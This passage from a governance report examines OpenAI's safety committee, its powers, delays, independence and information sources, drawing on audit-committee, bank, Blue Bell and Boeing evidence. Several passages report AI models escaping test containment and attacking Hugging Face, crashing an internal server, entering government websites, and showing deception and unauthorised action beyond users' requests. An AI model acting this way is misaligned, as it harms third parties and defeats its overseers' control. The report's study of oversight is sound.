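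OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain. The coalition also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee will keep its rights after the company goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

### A board that fired the chief executive

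Legal powers don't guarantee control. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board could fire the chief executive, a stronger power than halting a launch. It fired Sam Altman that November and rehired him the same month.

Testimony about these events came out in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The local news site Piedmont Exedra describes a video deposition by Natasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018 and voted to remove Altman. She said the nonprofit's structure depended on leaders keeping the board informed, and that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Their other concerns included Altman's resistance to oversight and complaints from senior colleagues. After the firing, she heard that Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees and describing it as an "evil coup".

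McCauley resigned when Altman returned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that two independent directors left and that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

McCauley had lost a fight with Altman, and Musk's lawyers were trying to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so the jury heard one side's account of Altman's honesty. But nobody disputes that the board fired Altman, reinstated him and then lost two of its members. This fits the models in which a successful chief executive can bargain for a different board and directors who object risk losing their seats.

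The episode may make safety committees look weaker than they are. Firing a chief executive forces employees and investors to take sides, which a two-week delay does not do. A committee that can delay a launch may therefore find its power easier to use than a board that can only fire the chief executive who ordered the launch.

A committee also can't delay a release if managers launch the model without telling it. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former law school dean and their paid expert witness, assumed for the sake of argument that this was true. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

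### Two formal delays

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its power comes from the same trial. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Kolter said it had also asked for information or more data before its final review "many other times", which also delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

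Requests for information were apparently more common than refusals, as at the Israeli companies. Kolter's account is sworn testimony, so it deserves more weight than a press release, though he has an obvious interest in describing the committee as effective.

Whether two delays is a lot depends on how many releases the independent committee reviewed in the roughly 20 months it had existed. If it reviewed 20 major releases, it formally delayed 10% of them, four times the rate at which the Israeli directors rejected proposals in full or in part. If it reviewed 80, counting minor versions, it delayed 2.5%, the same as the directors' rate. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

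The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because managers may have accepted the committee's right to delay releases, or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. Kolter's testimony doesn't include a case in which the chief executive wanted to launch and the committee refused.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table shows the main decisions and who made them, based on Not For Private Gain's account.

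| Date in 2026 | Decision or event | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious agent activity to a test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests, three days after agents had crashed an internal server. | The company; no person or committee named |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which had already reported the attack publicly. | The company |
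| August 18 | OpenAI promised new safeguards and slower training. | The company |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarted its largest training run. | The company |

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part in the decisions that led to the attack, or whether anyone had told it about earlier failures to contain the agents. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee its investigation afterwards.

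The incident shows a limit of authority over releases, because the harm came from models that OpenAI had not released. The memorandum covers "model development and deployment", so the committee's approval right may extend to testing. But a committee that reviews a model only shortly before launch would not have had a chance to intervene in June.

Most audit committee research examines whether managers pass on what they know, but in this case the managers didn't yet know about the problem. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and even completely honest managers couldn't have warned the committee before then. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. In an audit committee's terms, this was close to a material weakness, a gap in controls that let a serious problem go undetected. A safety committee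 would need reports on such gaps as well as on the models.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found similar escapes in their own internal tests. OpenAI's incident is therefore weak evidence that its committee did worse than other companies' boards. But Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's case was the most serious, and that the company could have foreseen and avoided it.

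The coalition also criticises the thresholds that OpenAI uses to decide when a model is safe to release. These are in its Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025. The framework contains no safeguards for models with "critical" abilities because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then found that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability, and had to devise safeguards while the model was in development. If the committee approves launch criteria, as OpenAI said in 2024, it shares responsibility for the missing safeguards.

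In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate document to comply with California and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's existing one, since California can fine the company for breaking the new document but not for breaking stricter promises that appear only in the old one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, states that the two documents together describe the company's practices and that OpenAI will keep using and developing the old one.

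### A new member who has studied the risks

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center to study how to tell whether a model could threaten the people who built it.

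In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but described the appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

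Christiano has the kind of expertise that the early accounting studies favour, because he has worked directly on the problem the committee must judge. He would also pass the NYSE's test for former employees, which covers only the past three years. The co-option measure classes both Christiano and Nakasone as co-opted because they joined the board after Altman became chief executive. That seems misleading for a director who publicly doubts that the company is on track.

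Christiano's effect on the committee will depend on its other members. A second expert makes it harder for managers to get their way by persuading Kolter alone, and gives the committee someone who can check Kolter's judgment. The appointment may also satisfy paragraph 14 of the memorandum, which gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to name a second director who would stay off the company's board. Christiano's statement mentions a seat only on the nonprofit's board. Shortly before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had complained that OpenAI had not yet named this second director.

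### One model launched and one withheld

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the week before Christiano's appointment, about six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that the committee has the final say on such releases. If so, the committee either approved the launch or chose not to stop it. The article also reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its approach to safety.

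The decision to launch is at least as important a test of the committee as any delay. It may have been right, because the new safeguards may have been good enough and outside customers may pose different risks from an experiment inside the company. But without the committee's reasons, outsiders can't tell a careful approval from a routine one. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The report doesn't show what the committee knew at launch.

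On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would hold back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh its greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

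Some news reports call this a delay and others call it a cancellation. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the October release but said it would use the same underlying model for future versions.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Beaumont and Jackson both attribute it to OpenAI, citing Jain, and neither mentions the committee. The committee could have ordered the delay, approved it on managers' recommendation, or heard about it afterwards.

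If the committee overruled managers who wanted to launch the model, this would be the strongest evidence so far of substantive independence. If managers withheld the model because they expected the committee to object, the committee still deserves some of the credit. If managers would have withheld it anyway, the decision shows that OpenAI's safety staff have influence, but it isn't evidence about the committee.

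Public pressure could also explain the decision. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to hold back a model. Jackson notes that the announcement came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

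Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects to a private company making it, and expects that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) would be tempted to launch despite similar concerns. Even a perfectly independent safety committee wouldn't resolve this objection, because it controls only its own company's releases. Regulators wouldn't fully replace committees, though, because a regulator would also depend on someone inside the company to notice and report a bad result.

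### Staff and business ties

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they work on grants and general operations. As of September, it had no chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, came closest to replying at the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Keeping safety researchers close to the models they study makes sense, but the committee exists to check the company's work. If only the company's employees can explain that work, the committee depends on the people it oversees. Boards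 without cybersecurity experts had the same problem in Lowry and colleagues' interviews.

The coalition's argument relies on a lack of public evidence, which does not prove that the committee lacks help. Under paragraph 13, the committee could borrow company staff without announcing it. But those staff might hesitate to embarrass their managers, since they would later return to the company. An audit committee avoids some of this problem by hiring and paying the outside auditor itself.

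The coalition also objects to directors' business ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. According to Not For Private Gain, most directors either run companies that are significant customers or have other interests in the industry. Altman is the only director who is an employee, so the company's board can still have an independent majority under a narrow definition of independence. The memorandum lets that board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgment.

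Audit committee researchers might class such people as grey directors, though Felo and Solieri's results suggest that business ties are not always harmful. A large customer may want OpenAI's models to be reliable, but it may also want the newest model soon, and it bears little of the harm if someone else misuses that model.

The ties matter mainly because the nonprofit's board controls the Safety and Security Committee's membership and resources, though none of this shows that a customer sits on the committee. Before Christiano's appointment, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Those directors must take annual training, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers, on their separate duties to the nonprofit and the company.

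### A letter from dismissed safety staff

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They wrote to the committee, to the company's internal Safety Advisory Group and to the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI handled them, made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

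Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was negotiating with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The three say they acted within the company's rules, which were changing during the investigation, and deny leaking information to the press. Wang also describes accidentally opening a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, after the company had failed to remove Wang's access, and reporting it within minutes.

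This is the employees' account of a dispute with their former employer, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to fire them. A company has to protect its secrets, and staff can't decide for themselves what to share with outsiders. The letter is better evidence about how the firings affected colleagues than about who was right, but the fears it reports are hard to measure.

The effect on colleagues may matter more to the committee than the merits of the three cases. Its members rely on safety staff to tell them what managers leave out. Employees who believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator may also become more careful about what they tell directors. Heads of internal audit described a similar fear of retribution.

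OpenAI's written protections are weaker than some of its competitors'. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because it mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic scored 90%. Its staff can anonymously report violations of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer can go to the board.

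Fama and Jensen expected boards to protect their inside sources, but the California memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee no say over the dismissal of safety staff. The three employees asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside experts and to keep Altman's September promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators.

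## Which conditions a safety committee needs before it can delay a launch

A safety committee can delay a launch only if its members learn about a problem, understand it, are willing to act on it and have the power to make the company wait. In the earlier release example, a committee that lacked information, understanding or will made no difference. A committee without power can only advise. How much of each of these four things a committee needs is less certain.

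The table gives a minimum test for each condition. The studies don't supply exact cut-offs, so figures such as "two weeks" and "two members" are judgments.

| Condition | Minimum test | Evidence | Does it carry over to AI? | Needed or helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a launch | The committee can stop any launch and hears of each one in time | Inference | Yes | Needed |
| Approval before launch | No new frontier model launches without the committee's recorded approval | Inference from economic models | Yes | Helpful |
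| Secure seats | The chief executive can't get members removed for delaying a launch | Moderate: models, co-option studies, OpenAI in 2023 | Yes | Needed |
| Independence | Most members have no job at the company, no shares in it and no friendship with its chief executive | Good on friendship, moderate on shares, mixed on formal rules | Yes, and shares matter more | Needed for a majority, helpful for the rest |
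| Expertise | Two members have designed or run model tests | Moderate: early studies of accountants | Partly, because AI knowledge dates faster | One needed, a second helpful |
| Standing | The experts have enough status to oppose the chief executive | Limited: mainly one large study | Partly | Helpful |
| Full and early results | Members get all test results, and a list of cancelled tests, two weeks before the company sets a launch date | Moderate: rule changes and interviews | Yes, and it matters more | Needed |
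| A source managers don't control | Safety staff meet members alone, or the committee employs its own analysts | Limited: small interview studies | Yes | One needed, both helpful |
| Reach before launch | The committee approves the rules for training and internal use, and can halt either | Inference from incidents | No audit equivalent | Needed for harm before launch |

### Power to stop a launch

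The case for release authority is mostly logical, because US audit committees all have similar powers.

A company can require the safety committee's approval for each launch, or let launches go ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters most when managers are late with the test results. A launch that needs approval has to wait, but if the committee can only object, its members must either stop the launch without seeing the results or let it go ahead.

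In the release example, a committee that reads the results saves 4.6 per model compared with launching without reading them, while a full delay costs 20. Waiting for late results is therefore worthwhile if the wait costs less than 23% of a full delay. If a full delay lasts two months and its cost builds up evenly, the committee can wait about two weeks. An approval rule also gives managers a reason to hand over the results quickly, because doing so ends the wait.

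Part-time members couldn't approve every minor update. A workable rule would probably require the committee's approval for new frontier models and for any change that removes a safeguard, and let members object to any other change.

Members also need protection from being removed by people who oppose their decisions. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) suggests borrowing from US agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and are protected from removal without cause. Much shorter terms might be enough for a safety committee. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a hostile board needs more than two years to replace a majority, which is longer than a dispute over one launch is likely to last. However, fixed terms also protect weak members whom the chief executive picked.

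Caputo wants similar protection for the company's safety teams, with the board ratifying appointments and a separate fund paying for their work. In 2024, OpenAI's leadership appointed the internal group that reviewed model risks, and the board relied on that group for information. A chief executive who controls such a group can weaken a committee without changing the committee's powers.

### Information that managers don't control

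Managers may settle a dispute before the committee hears of it, so members should receive both the testing team's first recommendation and the one managers eventually agreed to. They should receive them before the company promises customers a release date.

Raw results are of limited use to committee members who don't have time to read them. Suppose a team of 20 tests a model for six weeks, which is 600 working days. Four committee members who each spend two days on the release have eight working days in total. They can check only a sample of the work, and someone other than the managers who want to launch should choose it.

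A committee that can speak privately with staff has less need for its own analysts, and vice versa. Staff know more about the model, but analysts the committee hires have less to fear from the chief executive. If a committee relies on staff, the company should also need its consent to dismiss the head of safety testing. No study has tested such a rule on safety committees, but some heads of internal audit feared retribution, which is a reason to want one.

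### Members who can judge a result and are willing to object

In the independence test, the requirement that committee members not be friends of the chief executive has the strongest support. It should also apply well to AI safety committees, since loyalty to a chief executive doesn't depend on whether the dispute is about revenue or biological weapons. Formal independence is easier to check but has weaker support.

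A safety committee needs an independent majority because the other members could otherwise outvote those willing to object. Making every member independent is probably worthwhile too, given the studies of auditors' warnings.

Committee members should receive their pay in cash rather than shares. They should also avoid large stakes in the company's rivals, chip suppliers and cloud providers, because a delay could change the value of those stakes. The advice about other companies is an inference from the experiments on pay, which tested only shares in the company itself.

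Few people have both tested frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them, so some companies will have to compromise on independence. The evidence suggests that an old working relationship is more acceptable than a friendship or a shareholding. A researcher who left the company years ago and has sold their shares may be a reasonable choice, though probably less useful than an expert with no ties.

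The committee needs at least one expert, and a second can check the first one's work. A famous member who can't understand a test report doesn't count towards the committee's expertise or its standing.

### Where the comparison is weakest

A safety committee has neither settled rules like those of accounting nor an auditor who must sign an opinion. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes AI standards and evaluation methods as still at an early stage. Outside testers examine particular model abilities and safeguards, but Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that anyone independently checks a company's overall governance and controls.

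Safety committee members who refuse a launch have to defend their own judgment, and managers can call them timid. Setting thresholds before the tests begin helps, because members can point to a rule that managers accepted before they knew the results. But a threshold may be missing for the danger that appears, as OpenAI found when it had no safeguards ready for critical hacking ability. Independence and expertise probably matter more on a safety committee than on an audit committee, because its members can more easily talk themselves into approving a launch.

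Competition also changes the decision. If a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous model, a delay may prevent only part of the harm. The committee should delay when:

chance of a defect × harm × share of the harm that delay prevents > cost of delay

In the release example, a flagged model has an expected harm of 47 and a delay costs 20, so the delay must prevent at least 43% of the harm to be worthwhile. If customers start leaving for the rival and the cost rises to 30, the delay must prevent at least 64%. Managers can therefore argue for a launch without disputing the test results. Audit committees rarely face this argument, because a competitor's false accounts don't make a company's own false accounts less harmful.

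The argument is often weaker than it sounds, because the rival's model may have different defects and two dangerous models can do more harm than one. Members should ask for evidence about the rival's plans and safeguards, just as they would for a claim about their own company's model.

When defects are rare but severe, committee members who do their job perfectly will still look wrong most of the times they delay a release. Suppose that only 1% of models are defective, but each defect causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. In every 1,000 models, the same test flags 8 of the 10 defective ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones. A flagged model has a 7.5% chance of being defective, so releasing it has an expected loss of 75 and the committee should delay. But 99 of its 107 delays, or 93%, hold back a sound model.

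A committee that approves every launch has an 82% chance of getting through 20 launches without releasing a defective model. Audit committees can learn from restatements, which are fairly common, but a safety committee may get no such feedback until something terrible happens. Its members need protection from removal partly because even well-judged delays will look unnecessary.

A committee should require stronger evidence before the company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, because the company can't recall them afterward. It can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

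The power to delay a release doesn't by itself cover what happens before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Gomez and colleagues point out that an unreleased model can cause harm if staff misuse it, someone steals it or it acts harmfully on its own. They also point out that outside checks mostly don't cover a company's internal use of its models.

A committee that meets a few times a year can't approve every experiment or respond within hours if a model escapes. It could instead approve the rules for containing models, require prompt reports of every breach, and give the head of safety the power to stop a training run or test immediately. Audit committee research provides no evidence on whether this would work.

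### Evidence from banks

Banks are a closer match for AI companies in one respect, because their worst risks are rare, large losses that highly paid staff have reasons to ignore. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored the strength of each group's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009, using six features:

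- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether the risk committee met more often than average

Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Across the whole period, a bank also had lower tail risk after years when its own score was higher, which fixed differences between banks can't explain.

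But a change in a bank's attitude to risk could also explain this result, if the bank cut its risks and strengthened its controls at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli consider the two explanations very hard to separate, although further tests suggested that changing attitudes did not fully explain the result. They also found that banks with high tail risk in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following decade, which suggests that some banks had a risky culture that the crisis didn't change.

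Four of the six features describe the chief risk officer and two describe the committee, so the study gives more support to having a powerful head of safety inside an AI company than to any particular kind of board committee. It also suggests that creating the position does little by itself. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, including those that the crisis hit hardest. Even in 2009, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 44% of the banks.

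In 69% of the annual records, no independent director on the bank's risk committee had worked in finance. Banks whose independent directors had more financial experience tended to have weaker risk management departments, and Ellul and Yerramilli think experienced directors and strong departments are substitutes. Banks may treat them that way, but a department still needs directors who understand its warnings.

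The crisis tested how these banks handled a rare danger, and AI safety committees haven't had such a test. But share prices reflect only investors' losses, so the study can't show whether strong risk management protected the public.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

Two Delaware cases concern boards that lacked a system for overseeing safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. A listeria outbreak in 2015 had killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products. According to a case summary on Midpage, a legal research site, the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no arrangement for regular safety reports, and that its minutes never mentioned repeated positive tests for listeria.

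The court also doubted the independence of a director who had spent decades at Blue Bell and risen with the help of the family that ran it. The family had also supported a campaign that got a building named after him. *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019), a note by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, explains that the court thought any realistic view of independence must take friendships into account. Accounting researchers reached the same view in a different way.

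The case went to trial in February 2026. The vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time, Paul Kruse, stopped further testing and sold the products (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). Kruse described monthly board meetings with detailed minutes and said the company's leaders regularly reviewed safety inspections (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because a board can meet every month and still miss a danger if the chief executive can stop the test that would reveal it. A safety committee should therefore see a list of cancelled tests.

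Delaware law requires much less than the tests in the table. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) explains that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company and are liable only for sustained or systematic failures. After the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said a win for the directors was highly probable. Settlements in other oversight cases, including one for $190 million at Meta, still give boards a reason to set up committees. But a committee that exists mainly to protect directors from lawsuits may do little more than keep good records of its meetings.

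In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes. By then, Boeing had already created the safety committee its board had lacked. Boeing (2019) announced a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, whose three members were a retired admiral trained on nuclear submarines, the head of an electricity company and a former airline chief executive. The board also recommended a new safety organisation that would report to both senior managers and the committee and investigate anonymous concerns. The announcement mentioned no power to stop deliveries.

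In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that workers told investigators they felt pressure to work too fast and had to do jobs they weren't qualified for. Funk (2025) reports in *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off Boeing* that the head of the US transport safety board said the accident should never have happened and blamed both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

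Congress ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews for the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in February 2024. The panel found that employees didn't trust the reporting system to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who didn't consistently enter the concerns into the company's safety system. Some managers who set employees' pay could also end up investigating reports from their own departments. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022.

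Boeing had a board committee, a reporting line, a hotline, a regulator and much more settled safety standards than AI companies have, yet bad news still didn't get past managers. A safety committee's analysts therefore probably need to speak to staff several levels below the head of testing. The panel didn't judge Boeing's committee, though, and one accident can't show that the committee made no difference.

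The choice of members may have mattered too. All three were among the directors whom shareholders sued over the earlier crashes. One of them, Lawrence Kellner, had been a director since 2011 and had led the audit committee (Fortune, 2024). Directors who oversaw a failure have a reason not to look too closely at its causes, even if they are formally independent.

### Requiring committees and internal auditors

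One proposal would amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a law could give these committees the secure authority that audit committees get from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But Boeing's experience and the studies of early audit committees suggest that merely requiring a committee to exist would achieve little. A useful law would specify the committee's powers, budget and access to staff, and the rules for removing its members.

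A law in one state might also be easy to avoid. Bloomberg Government describes companies leaving Delaware for states such as Texas, where the law presumes that directors act in good faith. Congress avoided this problem with audit committees by imposing its requirements through stock exchange listing rules, but those rules don't apply to AI companies that haven't listed their shares.

Another proposal would give the board its own source of information. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should have internal auditors who report directly to the board and are separate from both the people who build models and the safety staff who advise them. These auditors could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

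Gomez and colleagues divide what such a team could check into three levels. Checks on models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and quickly go out of date. Checks on surrounding systems include security and monitoring. Checks on governance cover release decisions and the ways staff can override controls, and they are the cheapest and stay valid longest. A governance auditor could find out whether any model had launched without the committee's approval, or whether managers had left a result out of the committee's papers.

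An annual audit would miss several launches, since Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release about every 110 days. OpenAI planned an even shorter gap between GPT-6 Astra and its next model. It might be sensible to combine a yearly audit of governance with quick checks before each major launch. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists, because insiders can see sensitive material more safely and outsiders add credibility.

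Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows the company down, depends on the skill of individual auditors and can fall under senior managers' control. Management control is the most serious of these weaknesses for a safety committee, because internal auditors at listed companies often take problems to managers first. The proposal would be stronger if the committee hired the head of audit, set that person's pay and had to approve any dismissal.

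The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI moves slightly in this direction. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign it must assign responsibility for checking their risk management and must report the results to the board or a similar body. They can choose who does the checking.

### Investors and a determined chief executive

Some critics doubt that any internal body can resist strong enough pressure to launch. Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who argues that an internal safety team or committee won't survive unless the company's basic structure includes a counterweight to the chief executive. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 supports this view, and Caputo adds that almost half of the company's AI safety researchers left after the board changed.

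A chief executive who faces a delay can wait or fight the committee. Suppose each week of delay costs the company $50 million, and a fight would cost $400 million in lawsuits, resignations and lost customers. A chief executive who cares only about the company's money would accept a delay of up to eight weeks. If a rival's launch raises the weekly cost to $200 million, the limit falls to two weeks.

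The conditions in the table work partly by making it riskier for a chief executive to fight the committee. Having to break a legal agreement, explain a member's removal and overrule a respected expert is riskier than quietly replacing the committee. But investors can press for a launch by threatening to withhold money until it happens.

OpenAI's committee has formally delayed two releases, so critics overstate their case when they claim that no committee can ever delay a launch. They are probably right about long delays, though. A well-designed committee can delay a release for the few weeks it takes to fix a danger, but if the fix takes a year, a government would probably have to hold back both the company and its rivals.

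## How outsiders could verify that a committee has these conditions

Investors in a listed company can look up who sits on its audit committee, how often it met and which member counts as the financial expert. Outsiders can learn the same things about an AI company's safety committee only if the company chooses to publish them. Several new laws and agreements give outsiders some information, but most of them cover the company's models and provide little about the committee.

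### How outsiders check an audit committee

Item 407 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, requires a listed company to name its audit committee's members, describe the committee's work, give the number of meetings it held that year and state whether it has a written charter. The company must also name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings they should have attended. If the board judged a director independent after considering an outside tie, the company must describe the kind of tie.

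Carcello and colleagues used directors' biographies to separate the accountants from the executives whom companies had also labelled financial experts. But Item 407 doesn't cover friendships, so Bruynseels and Cardinaels had to look for them in a commercial database.

The committee's annual report is closer to boilerplate. The rule prescribes most of its content: members discussed the accounts with managers, discussed certain matters with the auditor, received a letter about the auditor's independence and recommended the accounts to the board. A diligent committee and a passive one can therefore publish almost identical reports. In 2015, the SEC asked for comments on requiring committees to explain how they oversee the auditor, but it did not adopt a rule.

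Two US auditing standards add a check by the auditor, who has seen the committee at work. One of them, AS 1301, requires the auditor to tell the committee about significant difficulties during the audit, such as managers who delayed or withheld information. The auditor must also report significant disagreements with managers, even if they have been settled. But the auditor doesn't have to report differences of opinion that arose from incomplete facts or preliminary information and were later resolved. This exception may be one reason audit partners still describe contentious issues that managers and auditors settle before the committee sees them.

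AS 2201, which covers audits of a company's financial controls, lists ineffective oversight by the audit committee as one sign of a material weakness. An auditor who concludes that the committee's oversight is ineffective must tell the full board in writing. If the auditor also finds a material weakness, the auditor must publish an adverse opinion on the company's controls.

The auditor's letter to the board is private, so outsiders can't count how often auditors fault a committee. Public admissions of weak oversight come largely from very small companies without a working audit committee, and most of those companies are exempt from having an auditor examine their controls. At large companies, such findings are probably rare. The committee hires and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to hesitate before calling it ineffective. Bruynseels and Cardinaels's results on material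 weaknesses suggest that auditors may even be least likely to report problems where committees are weakest.

### What AI companies must show, and to whom

The main US law is California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The European equivalent is the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The table compares these with the other ways outsiders can learn about a company's safety decisions.

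| Source | Who sees what | Who can redact | Does it cover the committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public sees a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The company, if it gives reasons | Only through "internal governance practices" |
| EU code | EU officials see a full report on each model | The company, but only where national security law requires it | Partly: how the company decided to go ahead |
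| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The public sees all of it | OpenAI writes it | In one sentence |
| Attorneys general | State officials see the committee's contract and meet company leaders | Officials decide what to publish | Yes |
| OpenAI's annual mission report | The public should see all of it | OpenAI writes it | Only if OpenAI chooses |
| Share offering documents | Investors and the public see them | The company, for immaterial private details | Partly |
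| Assessors inside Anthropic | METR staff see much of what employees see | Anthropic, narrowly | Mainly models and safeguards |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Four organisations see selected models and records | OpenAI, for confidential information | No, but the committee receives at least one full report |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. When one of these developers releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to name the directors who oversee safety or say whether they approved the release.

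The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company falsely announced that its safety committee had approved a model, California could probably act. But a company that never mentions its committee has made no false statement, so the ban gives companies a reason to publish less about their committees.

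SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers can't punish safety staff for taking such concerns to the attorney general. These rules could help directors learn of bad news that a manager would have withheld, although the reports go to the directors in general and not to a safety committee.

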